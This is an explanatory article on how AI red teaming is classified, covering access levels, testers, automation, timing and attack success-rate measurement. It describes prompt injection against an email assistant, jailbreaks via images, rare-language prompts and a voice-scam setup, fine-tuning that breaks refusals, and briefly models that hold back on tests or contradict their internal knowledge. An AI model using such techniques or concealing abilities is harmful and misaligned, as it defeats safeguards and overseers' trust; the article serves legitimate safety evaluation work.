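# How AI Red Teaming Is Classified: Access, Performer, Automation, Frequency and Lifecycle Stage

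## What red teaming is and what an engagement consists of

Red teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) system means attacking it in a structured way to find its failures before others do. The attackers, who may be people or programs, might try to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, or make an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) leak its user's files. They record what worked so that the developer can fix the failures. An engagement is one bounded piece of this work, with a target, a team, a level of access, rules and an end. An organisation's programme consists of the engagements and standing tests it runs on a system over time.

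President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues call that definition "strikingly vague" in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. It leaves open who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have, and what should happen to their findings.

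### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming began in the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). By the 1960s the US military was using the name "red team" for groups that played the Soviet Union in simulations. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red team units to argue against the department's own assumptions.

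The idea entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" for similar work, and many former hackers became professional testers. Software testers already distinguished black-box testing, in which they worked only with inputs and outputs, from white-box testing, in which they could see the source code. AI testers later adopted both terms. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI researchers outside military or security circles knew of red teaming when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise held until then.

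Red teaming came to mean something narrower as it moved from the military to AI. Military red teams questioned whole plans, including whether a plan was worth carrying out, whereas testing generative AI mostly consists of sending prompts to a finished model. The practitioners whom Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* disagreed about whether such prompting counts as red teaming. One security specialist said that his community does not accept tests for fairness or ethics as real red teaming. The wide definition is more useful here because developers and governments use the term that way.

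### Benchmarks, audits and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the same for every model, whereas red teamers adapt what they try to how the model responds. This matters because a model can withstand every attack on a known list and still fall to a new one, as Anthropic points out in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for its Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The two methods can overlap. Under the heading "External Red Teaming", the same document gives results on a set of 1,130 stored attacks that participants in a competition had devised against various models. The participants were red teaming when they found those attacks, but replaying them against a new model is much closer to benchmarking.

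An audit judges whether a system or an organisation complies with a stated standard. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one makes people share less about possible weaknesses. Staff who expect to be judged presumably have a reason to withhold such information.

Red teaming is harder to distinguish from penetration testing. In a penetration test, hired experts look for ways into a computer system. A red team starts from a particular adversary and asks which weaknesses that adversary would find and use. Much AI red teaming skips this preparation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on red teaming in computer security. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the parties settle goals and rules,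 and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that the two professions should merge because a real attacker targets the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or ordinary code.

### One engagement from start to finish

A hypothetical company is about to release an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The company is worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model processes. For example, an attacker could send the user an email that contains an instruction to forward confidential correspondence.

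The company first selects the version it means to release as the target, with the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and all safeguards in place. Safeguards are any measures that stop or detect harmful use, and a test without them would not show how the released version behaves.

The next part is the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can reach. Here the attacker is a stranger who wants internal messages and whose only access is sending the user email. Companies sometimes assume a stronger attacker than they expect to face. In several tests of Opus 5, Anthropic let the attacker practise on the same scenarios used for scoring and make many attempts at each, although real attackers usually have neither advantage.

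The team has four testers, two from the company and two from outside. They have black-box access, which means they can send messages and see what the assistant does but cannot look inside the model. Written rules of engagement limit them to test accounts and specify whom to call if they come across a real customer's data.

The testers prepare twenty scenarios, each with its own piece of information to steal, and make ten attempts at each, rewording the hidden instruction after every failure. The fixed quota is meant to spread their effort across all the scenarios. Feffer and colleagues found that testers under time pressure kept returning to risks where harmful output was easy to elicit and neglected others.

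A judge, which may be a person, another model or a simple script, then decides which attempts succeeded. In this case, a script checks whether the confidential text left the outbox. Judging is harder when the forbidden result is a kind of speech. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, though answering that request would hardly count as a failure.

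Twelve of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over five scenarios. The testers write a report with the messages that worked, the conditions, and the scenarios in which nothing worked. The company decides how much of this to publish. Feffer and colleagues studied six real exercises and found that the organisers of only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they found.

The company responds by adding a classifier, a small model that checks incoming mail for hidden instructions. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, so developers layer defences to make attacks harder.

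So the team tests again. It replays the twelve successful messages, then writes new ones, because the classifier may recognise only the old wording. It also checks that ordinary mail still gets through. According to Majumdar and colleagues, red teaming ends up being just for show unless someone tracks each finding, fixes it and verifies that the fix has caused no new problems.

### What an attack success rate measures

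The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden result. In the invented case, it is 12 out of 200, or 6 per cent. But many studies use the same name for the share of goals that the attacker reached. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the email assistant failed in 5 of the 20 scenarios in the same log, and the rate is 25 per cent. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes the opposite rule, under which a case counts only if all attempts succeed. By that rule, the rate for this log is zero.

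The rules can give very different results. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. When *p* is one half and *k* is ten, these chances are 99.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in a well-known comparison of two jailbreaks, methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One method had a reported success rate of 89 per cent and the other 31 per cent. For the first method, the experimenters had drawn 392 answers to each harmful prompt, under 49 settings of the model, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for judging. For the second, they had drawn only one answer per prompt. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer will succeed at least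 once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 prompts without a jailbreak to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, fifty times each, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one answer was judged a success. This was nearly as high as the 88 per cent scored by the best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, which used about the same number of tries but a different judge.

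Developers' own figures show the same effect. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a coding agent in 40 scenarios, with 200 prompt injection attempts in each and no additional safeguards. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, only 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. With numbers this small the change may be noise, but a reader who saw only one measure would misjudge the other.

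The success rate for many attempts can't be reliably calculated from the rate for one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Claude model: 4.7 per cent for a single strong attack, 33.6 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be more than 99 per cent. The actual rate is most likely lower because attacks succeed easily in some cases and hardly ever in others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by assigning each harmful request its own probability of success, and it writes the rate under *N* attempts as ASR@N to distinguish it from the single-attempt rate.

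Errors by the judge distort the figure too. If α is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50 per cent, scored by a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured failure rate is 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other. Judge errors especially distort low rates. A judge that wrongly counts one in a hundred failed attacks as a success would produce a rate of about 1 per cent for a system that nobody had broken, which is higher than the attempt-level rate for Opus 5.

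Some engagements do not need to measure a failure rate. A single successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and that may be all the test was meant to establish if the developer had thought the failure impossible. It does not show how often the failure would happen or whether a competitor's model is safer.

### The five axes

Suppose two developers each write in a report that their model "was red teamed." The first ran a single exercise a week before release, in which 200 members of the public each spent fifty minutes in a conference hall typing requests into the ordinary chat window. At the second, staff engineers wrote a program that uses the model's internal calculations to construct prompts that should defeat its refusals. The program runs every night during training on the latest checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model. Both developers were testing whether their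 model would give instructions for setting up a phishing website.

The conference could find a wide variety of tricks that ordinary people think of within an hour, but none that take a week to develop. The nightly program could find strings of characters that no person would think of typing, while retraining was still cheap, but it tested a model that no customer will ever use. The sentence shared by both exercises omits these differences.

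Real exercises differ about as much. Of the six that Feffer and colleagues studied, some used hand-picked experts, some used crowds, and some used language models to generate the attacks. The crowds worked under time limits and could access the model only through an API, while experts sometimes received versions without safety guardrails. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used early results to decide what to test next.

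These cases differ along the five axes described below. Public bodies and researchers have drawn up schemes that divide red teaming in other ways, but these axes cover the differences that come up most often.

| Axis | Question | Usual values |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How much of the model can testers reach? | Black-box (inputs and outputs only); grey-box (part of the internals); white-box (the internals in full) |
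| Performer | Who carries out the testing? | The developer's own staff; outside experts; government institutes; embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer; crowdworkers or the public |
| Automation | How much of the work do programs do? | Manual; automated; mixed |
| Lifecycle stage | When in the system's life does the test happen? | During training; before release; during internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model; after release |
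| Cadence | How often does the testing happen? | Once; at fixed intervals; after set events, such as a new version; continuously |

The conference test was black-box, public and manual, and was done once, before release. The nightly program was white-box, in-house and automated, and ran daily during training.

The axes describe how a test was run, not which harms the testers looked for. Every entry in the table would be the same if the visitors in the conference hall had looked for racist jokes or leaked medical records instead of phishing instructions. A reader has to go to the threat model to find out which harms a test covered.

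## How published guides classify red teaming

The main published guides classify red teaming differently from the five axes, partly because some guides are for planning a test and others are for describing an attack that worked. Two teams that follow different guides can therefore record quite different facts about the same engagement.

### Five schemes compared

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to the five axes. It is a manual for companies that build or supply systems based on language models, and in it the institute sorts tests in three ways:

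- by how much the testers know beforehand about the system's internal structure, which is nothing in a black-box test, part of it in a grey-box test and enough of it in a white-box test;
- by environment, which may be the live system, a staging copy that closely resembles it, or the environment in which developers build it;
- by how the testers carry out attacks, which they can do by hand, with a tool that runs through a stored list, or with an AI agent that receives a goal and writes its own attacks.

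Testing the live system can slow it down for real users, and the team may have to suspend some defences first. Testing a staging copy avoids disrupting users, but the results may not hold for the live system. The guide also has chapters on who should test and when, though the institute does not define named types for either.

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues responded to the vagueness they had criticised in official definitions by drawing up a list of questions instead of a set of types. Organisers answer some questions before an exercise, some during it and some afterwards. Several correspond to an axis, such as what access participants have to the model and at what stage of its lifecycle they test it. Others concern how much risk the organisers will accept, who may read the results and who must fix the problems. Because organisers answer in their own words, their answers show how exercises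 differ but don't sort them into classes.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents the ontology that Microsoft's AI red team uses. It has five parts: the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. For the email assistant, the actor is a stranger, the technique is prompt injection, the weakness is that the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and the impact is a leak of confidential messages. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The ontology does not cover who the testers were, how much they automated or when they did the work, because it describes attacks rather than testing engagements.

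The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free security guidance for programmers. Its *AI security testing* sets out eight steps, from defining the scope to retesting after repairs, then gives separate instructions for different parts of a system. The fifth scheme comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which compares the instructions testers receive.

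| Scheme | Access | Performer | Automation | Lifecycle stage | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Three types, by prior knowledge | Own red team or third party | Tools, manual work or AI agents | Before or after release | Periodic, and after set changes |
| Feffer and colleagues (2024) | Open question | Open questions on team membership | Open question on tools | Open question | Not asked |
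| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Only as a step in the attack | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| OWASP | Set separately for each test | Skills needed, but no classes | Manual or automated | At least before deployment | "Regularly", with no interval |
| Feffer and colleagues (2026) | In part, as the interface under attack | By expertise | Manual or automated | No entry | No entry |

Every scheme covers access, but each treats it differently. The schemes omit frequency more often than any other axis. A report that follows the 2024 questions or Microsoft's ontology may describe one exercise in detail without recording whether anyone repeated it.

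An international standard could bring these vocabularies together, but the one on red teaming is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is a planned technical specification meant to cover definitions, the choice of objectives, and methods for planning and running a test. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and in May 2026 DIN, the German standards institute, still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage of drafting. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, came out in November 2025 but gives only a general overview of testing AI systems. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a further part on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI.

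### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

For their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues collected 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 were manual and 190 automated. In an automated method, the instructions are usually a prompt that a person writes for the attacking model. The review describes thirteen dimensions in which instructions vary. The last column of the table gives the axis, if any, that corresponds to each dimension.

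| Dimension | Range in practice | Related axis |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Any bad behaviour, or one named risk area such as medicine | None |
| Instruction length | One line to several hundred words | None |
| Examples and demonstrations | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks | None |
| Definitions of harm | None, a short gloss, or a list of categories with criteria for each | None |
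| Participant expertise | No requirement, crowdworkers, or licensed professionals and security specialists | Performer |
| Attack target and surface | A chat window on a text model, or an API connection to a working agent | Access, in part |
| Activity guidelines | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits | None |
| Role in workflow | One role that only writes prompts, or separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting | None |
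| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or a score that the attacker sees after each attempt | None |
| Structural constraints | Free-form reports, or a fixed template | None |
| Resource limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a fixed number of queries | None |
| Synchronisation | Everyone at one event, or each tester alone at any hour | None |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prizes or an appeal to AI safety; for programs, a reward signal | None |

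Eleven of the thirteen dimensions fall outside the five axes. Two of the axes, lifecycle stage and frequency, have no counterpart among the thirteen dimensions, since testers could follow the same instructions once before release or every month afterwards.

Some of the missing dimensions affect what a test finds. When Anthropic hired crowdworkers for an exercise published in 2022, it asked them to make the AI "behave badly" and let them judge what that meant. A year earlier, Meta had given its testers a list of harm categories, including a definition of hate speech. Two such exercises could match on all five axes and still count different outputs as successes. Incentives probably matter too, because a tester on a flat fee has less reason to persist with a difficult target than one competing for a prize. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment with 22,500 attacks, the success rate varied with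 properties of the instructions, such as their length and whether they included examples.

This is a reason to publish the instructions along with the results. Some organisations withhold the instructions to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red teaming without describing any instructions. If the exact text is too dangerous to release, the review recommends that organisations describe it using the thirteen dimensions.

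Feffer and colleagues left out white-box attacks that use the model's weights or activations directly, without prompting or fine-tuning an attacker, because such attacks involve no instructions to compare. The 190 automated methods in the sample therefore underrepresent white-box access and are not a complete count of the field.

### Sorting by what is attacked

An alternative is to sort tests by their target, which may be the model alone, the application around it, or the whole technical stack, including servers and databases. Microsoft's team divides the products it has tested into "models" and "systems". A system is an assistant, plug-in or other application that contains a model.

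OWASP uses finer divisions. It splits an AI agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools it operates, the infrastructure, and the messages between agents. It splits a retrieval-augmented generation system, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt, into five layers, from where documents enter the system to where the model produces its answer.

The layer matters because a flaw in one may not show up when testing another. Suppose a company's assistant searches internal files, and an employee asks about a colleague's salary. The search component wrongly fetches the salary record, but the model declines to reveal it. A tester using the chat window sees only a correct refusal. OWASP advises testers to query the search index directly, with the credentials of different users, and to count the unauthorised record as a failure whatever the model does with it. Testers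 should also send forged commands straight to the gateway that controls an agent's tools, because a rule that exists only in the system prompt will not stop an injected instruction.

Sorting by target is independent of the five axes, because the same target can be tested in different ways. Outside experts could attack the search index by hand before release, and the company's own program could attack it every night afterwards. Similarly, two manual, in-house tests before release could have different targets, such as the model and the database.

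A single red-teaming exercise can combine white-box and black-box access. If a company owns its application's source code but rents the model from a supplier, its testers have white-box access to the application and black-box access to the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute treats such mixtures as common and tells planners to record whether each component is a commercial service, open-source software or the company's own work. Black-box testing is practically the only option for a commercial model. The term "white-box" is therefore of little use in a report unless the report also names the component.

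Classes based on layers also overlap, because a good attack often passes through several layers. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions. The attack moved from the model to ordinary code when they ran the script to extract private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that teams who test only the model, and ignore the input filters and databases around it, will find weaknesses that may not matter in the finished product and miss some that do.

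The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers work through the layers in order. They first try many known attacks on the model, usually with automated tools. These tools report many false successes, so experts check the results by hand. The team then adapts the confirmed attacks to the particular system and tests whether the harmful output causes damage there. For example, a destructive command from the model does no harm if the surrounding software blocks it.

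### Would two readers agree?

A classification is of little use if careful readers place the same engagement in different classes. The usual check is to have two readers classify the same list independently and count how often they agree. For the 2026 review, three people independently coded overlapping parts of the collection, but Feffer and colleagues discussed the disagreements without counting them. This is normal in qualitative research of this kind, but it leaves the reliability of the thirteen dimensions unknown. They also had to go over part of the material again because definitions of harm had been hard to separate from examples and from criteria for judging success. An AI research tool suggested some of the early structure. They checked every entry against the original sources, but acknowledge that the tool may have influenced which dimensions they noticed.

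The published coding shows a few signs of the problem. One appendix lists Anthropic's crowdworker exercise among those that placed no restrictions on testers' methods, but later uses it as an example of a rule against certain methods, because Anthropic told crowdworkers not to cover several topics in one conversation. The main text also cites the exercise as one that supplied no examples, whereas the appendix gives it a middle value on that dimension for suggesting topics and strategies. These discrepancies are small, and a minor rule may not be worth counting as a restriction. But they arose within a single team that had discussed its categories at length, and strangers applying the same scheme would presumably differ more.

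The values within a scheme also overlap:

- **Automation.** At least two works appear on both the manual and the automated list in the 2026 review. The Japanese types leave a gap as well. A program that calculates new attack strings from a model's internals does not replay a stored list, and it is not an AI agent following a strategy.
- **Performer.** An expert who has a language model draft the attacks fits two of the three kinds of team in the 2024 case studies by Feffer and colleagues, experts and language models. Separate axes for performer and automation avoid this, since the expert is the performer and the drafting counts as automation.
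- **Inside or outside.** Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Among them were developers' own staff, outsourced testers, employees of independent testing companies and university researchers. An outsourced tester is not on the developer's staff but may depend on it for work, so "outside" can suggest more independence than the tester has.
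- **Stage.** A model that its developer already uses internally, but has not released, is "before release" by the Japanese guide's timing and "in operation" by its list of environments.

Some of this overlap comes from dividing continuous quantities into classes. A tester may know nothing about a system, everything about it, or anything in between, and "grey-box" covers the whole middle range. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists grey-box testing as a separate type in one chapter and as a special case of white-box testing in another. Under the second approach, a tester who has seen only the system prompt gets the same label as one who has the model's full weights. The share of the work that is automated and the time between tests are also continuous. Lifecycle stages follow an order, but some are separated by actual events, such as a release. Performers fall most naturally into classes, although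 their expertise and independence vary by degree.

Any cut-off in a continuous quantity is somewhat arbitrary. The 2026 review groups manual exercises by number of testers: fewer than 100, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. An exercise with 100 testers is therefore classed with one of 999 rather than one of 99. Other authors number levels of access from AL1 to AL3, or divide a system's life into seven stages, but finer classes would still have arbitrary boundaries. Where a number exists, such as the hours worked or the days between tests, a report can give that instead.

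### One attack under two schemes

A case from Microsoft shows how differently two schemes can classify the same test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a scammer could use an advanced language model to deceive people over a voice call. The testers wrote a prompt that included advice on persuasion and got the model to accept the task by stating that nobody would be harmed. They then connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

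The middle column below follows Microsoft's published entries. The right-hand column applies the Japanese guide to the same account.

| Question | Microsoft's ontology | Japanese guide |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the testers imitate? | A scammer | Probably an outside attacker who reaches the model over the internet |
| What did they have to work with? | The model's API | Unclear, because the account does not give their prior knowledge |
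| What kind of attack was it? | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection |
| How did they carry it out? | No entry | Apparently by hand |
| In which environment? | No entry | Unclear |
| What was the impact? | The victim loses money or has their identity stolen | A risk scenario that the team writes before the test |

The second row reflects a disagreement about what "black-box" means. The test was black-box on the access axis used here because the testers only sent inputs and read outputs. The Japanese definition depends on what the testers knew. If they had studied the model's design beforehand, the same test would count as grey-box or white-box, even though anyone with an API key could have sent the same prompt. Both definitions are useful, because testers' access determines which attacks are possible and their knowledge affects how quickly they find one that works.

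The difference in the third row affects attack counts across reports. The Japan AI Safety Institute uses "direct prompt injection" for any malicious prompt that an attacker enters directly, including role-play and orders not to refuse. Microsoft's team takes its labels from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which lists jailbreaks and prompt injection separately.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are hard to tell apart even when they have separate entries. In another case, Bullwinkel and colleagues got a model to produce illegal content by writing the request across an image. The model had usually refused the same kind of request as text. They call the attack a jailbreak in the heading and prompt injection in the technique entry. In both cases, a user gets a model to act against its safety training, and they list insufficient safety training as the weakness. A count of prompt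 injections based on Microsoft's technique entries would include the image attack but not the scam, while one based on the Japanese definition would include both.

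## How much of the model testers can reach

A developer can give testers anything from an ordinary chat window to the complete model. The model contains a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. When someone types a message, the model uses the weights to compute intermediate values, called activations, and then a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Anyone who has the weights can also compute gradients, which show how the output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly.

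*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what outside testers may receive into levels, with separate grades for information and time.

| Level | What testers can do |
|---|---|
| No access before release | Use the product that customers get, once it is on sale |
| Black-box | Query the model before release; query checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read the model's raw reasoning; switch the classifiers on inputs and outputs on or off |
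| Grey-box | See the probability or raw score of each possible next token; change how the model picks tokens; fine-tune it on their own data; observe some activations; see the classifiers' responses |
| White-box | View and change all activations, gradients and raw scores; fine-tune the model towards an objective they define; inspect the classifiers directly |

### Access and knowledge

Like the Japanese guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these terms by knowledge. In its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. The taxonomy separately lists what an attacker can do, under "capabilities". These include query access (sending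 inputs and reading the results) and model control (changing the weights). The separation is useful because an attacker can know a lot about a model but have little access to it, such as a former employee who remembers how it was built but has only a customer's account.

Research on AI agents mixes two ideas: what testers know about a system and which of its internals they can reach. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines grey-box access as partial knowledge, such as the system prompt or the description of the agent's tools, but defines white-box access by weights and gradients. A tester who has read an agent's system prompt knows which rules to get around and which tools are worth hijacking, but still only sends messages. "Grey-box" can therefore mean either partial access to a system's internals or partial information about it.

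The three definitions give different labels to the same hypothetical testers:

| What the tester has | Charnock and colleagues | Shahriar and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat window and no other information | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| A chat window and the system prompt | Black-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Token probabilities and no other information | Grey-box | Unclear | Probably black-box |
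| The full weights, but no knowledge of the training data | White-box | White-box | Grey-box |

The last row describes most people who download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. From here on, the three labels refer to how much of the model's internals testers can reach.

### Black-box access

The black-box level in Charnock and colleagues' table includes far more access than a customer gets. Customers use the finished product with its safeguards on and usually a cap on the number of requests. Charnock and colleagues put testers with only this access on a separate level, because the safeguards can hide what the model can do and the cap may leave too few results for sound statistics.

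Suppose a chatbot gives no useful answer to any of 500 dangerous chemistry questions. A tester with a customer's account cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, refuses to share it, or writes an answer that a classifier then blocks. A tester with full black-box access can switch off the classifiers and find that the model itself refuses. The helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If it answers 400 of the questions correctly, the model has the knowledge and only the safeguards keep it from users.

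Testers who can read the raw reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, may be able to tell whether a model that did badly on a test was unable to do the task or was holding back.

The access levels rank how much of a model's internals testers see, and the risk of misuse doesn't rise in the same order. Black-box testing of a helpful-only model keeps the internals secret, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model for help with a cyberattack. It is arguably more dangerous in the wrong hands than the released model's token probabilities, which count as deeper access.

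### What sampling can miss

With black-box access, testers learn about a model only from its answers to their prompts. If a failure has probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95 per cent chance requires *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) tries, which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. Testers therefore need about 300 tries to have that chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a hundred tries, and about 3,000 for one that happens once in a thousand.

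If testers see no failure in 3,000 tries, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. But the rate could still be one in a million. At that rate, a product with ten million conversations a day would fail about ten times a day, and the testers would have had only a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

The formula assumes that the testers' prompts resemble what users will type, but testers rarely know whether they do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones are relevant, and their guesses bias the result.

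Attackers are a bigger problem, because they don't pick prompts at random. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings, and someone who spins the dials blindly will probably need thousands of tries to open it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, forty tries are enough. People who attack a language model also use feedback from each try. When a rewording gets a slightly less guarded refusal, they build on it, so they can reach a failure that random sampling would almost never produce.

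This advantage is very large because there are so many possible inputs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Nobody will find one particular string by chance, but a search that improves a few tokens at a time might.

Testers with black-box access can also search for prompts that work. Casper and colleagues list methods that need only ordinary queries, such as programs that mutate successful prompts and keep the best, or attacking models that learn by trial and error. But the feedback is poor, since a hundred different prompts may all get the same refusal.

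### Grey-box access

Token probabilities give testers better feedback. Suppose a model is asked whether it would take a forbidden action, and it answers "yes" once in a thousand tries and "no" otherwise. A black-box tester needs about 3,000 tries for a good chance of seeing one "yes". A grey-box tester can read the probability of 0.001 from a single query. If rewording the question raises it to 0.01, the tester knows the change helped, even if the visible answer is still "no".

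The method works less well for long answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(answer) = P(*t*₁) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

This probability is for one exact wording, but a set of dangerous instructions could be worded in millions of ways. When testers are looking for a kind of content rather than a particular string, they still have to sample outputs, but they can change how the model picks tokens so that unlikely ones come up more often.

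Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, lets testers check whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to show it. Testers can't establish this with prompts alone, because a model may still have an ability that it never shows. A little further training often brings a suppressed ability back. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten examples were enough to break the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When customers can fine-tune a model through an API, testers who do the same are also directly testing something an attacker could do.

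Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning counts as white-box or grey-box access. In 2024 Casper and colleagues classified it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for testers who can also define the training objective. A report that says only "grey-box" therefore doesn't establish whether the testers could fine-tune the model.

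Grey-box testers can also see the score a classifier gives each message. The score shows how close the message came to getting through, while a black-box tester learns only whether it did. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in the UK and the US several versions of their classifiers, along with their scores.

All of this access reveals more than black-box access does. A model computes its token scores from a smaller set of internal values, and with enough scores an outsider can work out how large that set is. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues in which this kind of analysis revealed details of a model's size and architecture. Fine-tuning and classifier tests create a different risk, because the datasets that broke the refusals and the messages that got past the classifier would help attackers if they leaked.

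### White-box access

Gradients show how to change an input to make a mistake more likely. With an image classifier, a program can use them to nudge every pixel in that direction. Text is harder because a token cannot change by a tiny amount, only into another token. Programs that attack language models therefore use gradients to estimate which replacements look promising, try those, and repeat the process.

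Casper and colleagues argue that such programs find different kinds of failures, and find them faster. Black-box methods tend to produce prompts in ordinary language, while gradient-based methods often produce strings that look like gibberish. Testers who use only one approach will probably miss failures that the other would find, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that people find more weaknesses when they combine methods.

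White-box testers can also use a latent-space attack, in which they change the model's activations while it runs and leave the prompt unchanged. Ordinary users cannot do this, so a successful attack does not prove that a harmful prompt exists. But prompts affect the answer only through the activations, so a model that stays safe when testers change them directly has passed a harder test.

Testers can learn something just by reading a model's activations. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers to many conservative and liberal users, but may never ask the question on which the answers differ. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent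 the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. Correct predictions are weaker evidence, because the model may represent the information without using it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a model what the user's gender was. It replied that it had no information about this, but its activations contained strong signals for "female". The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it shows that activations can contradict an answer, but not how often they do.

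*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compares a white-box test for bias with a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs. The white-box test often found substantial bias where the black-box test found little. A second black-box test, which altered the inputs differently, confirmed that the first had missed real bias. A black-box test could therefore detect the bias, but the testers needed white-box access to learn that their first set of inputs was the wrong one.

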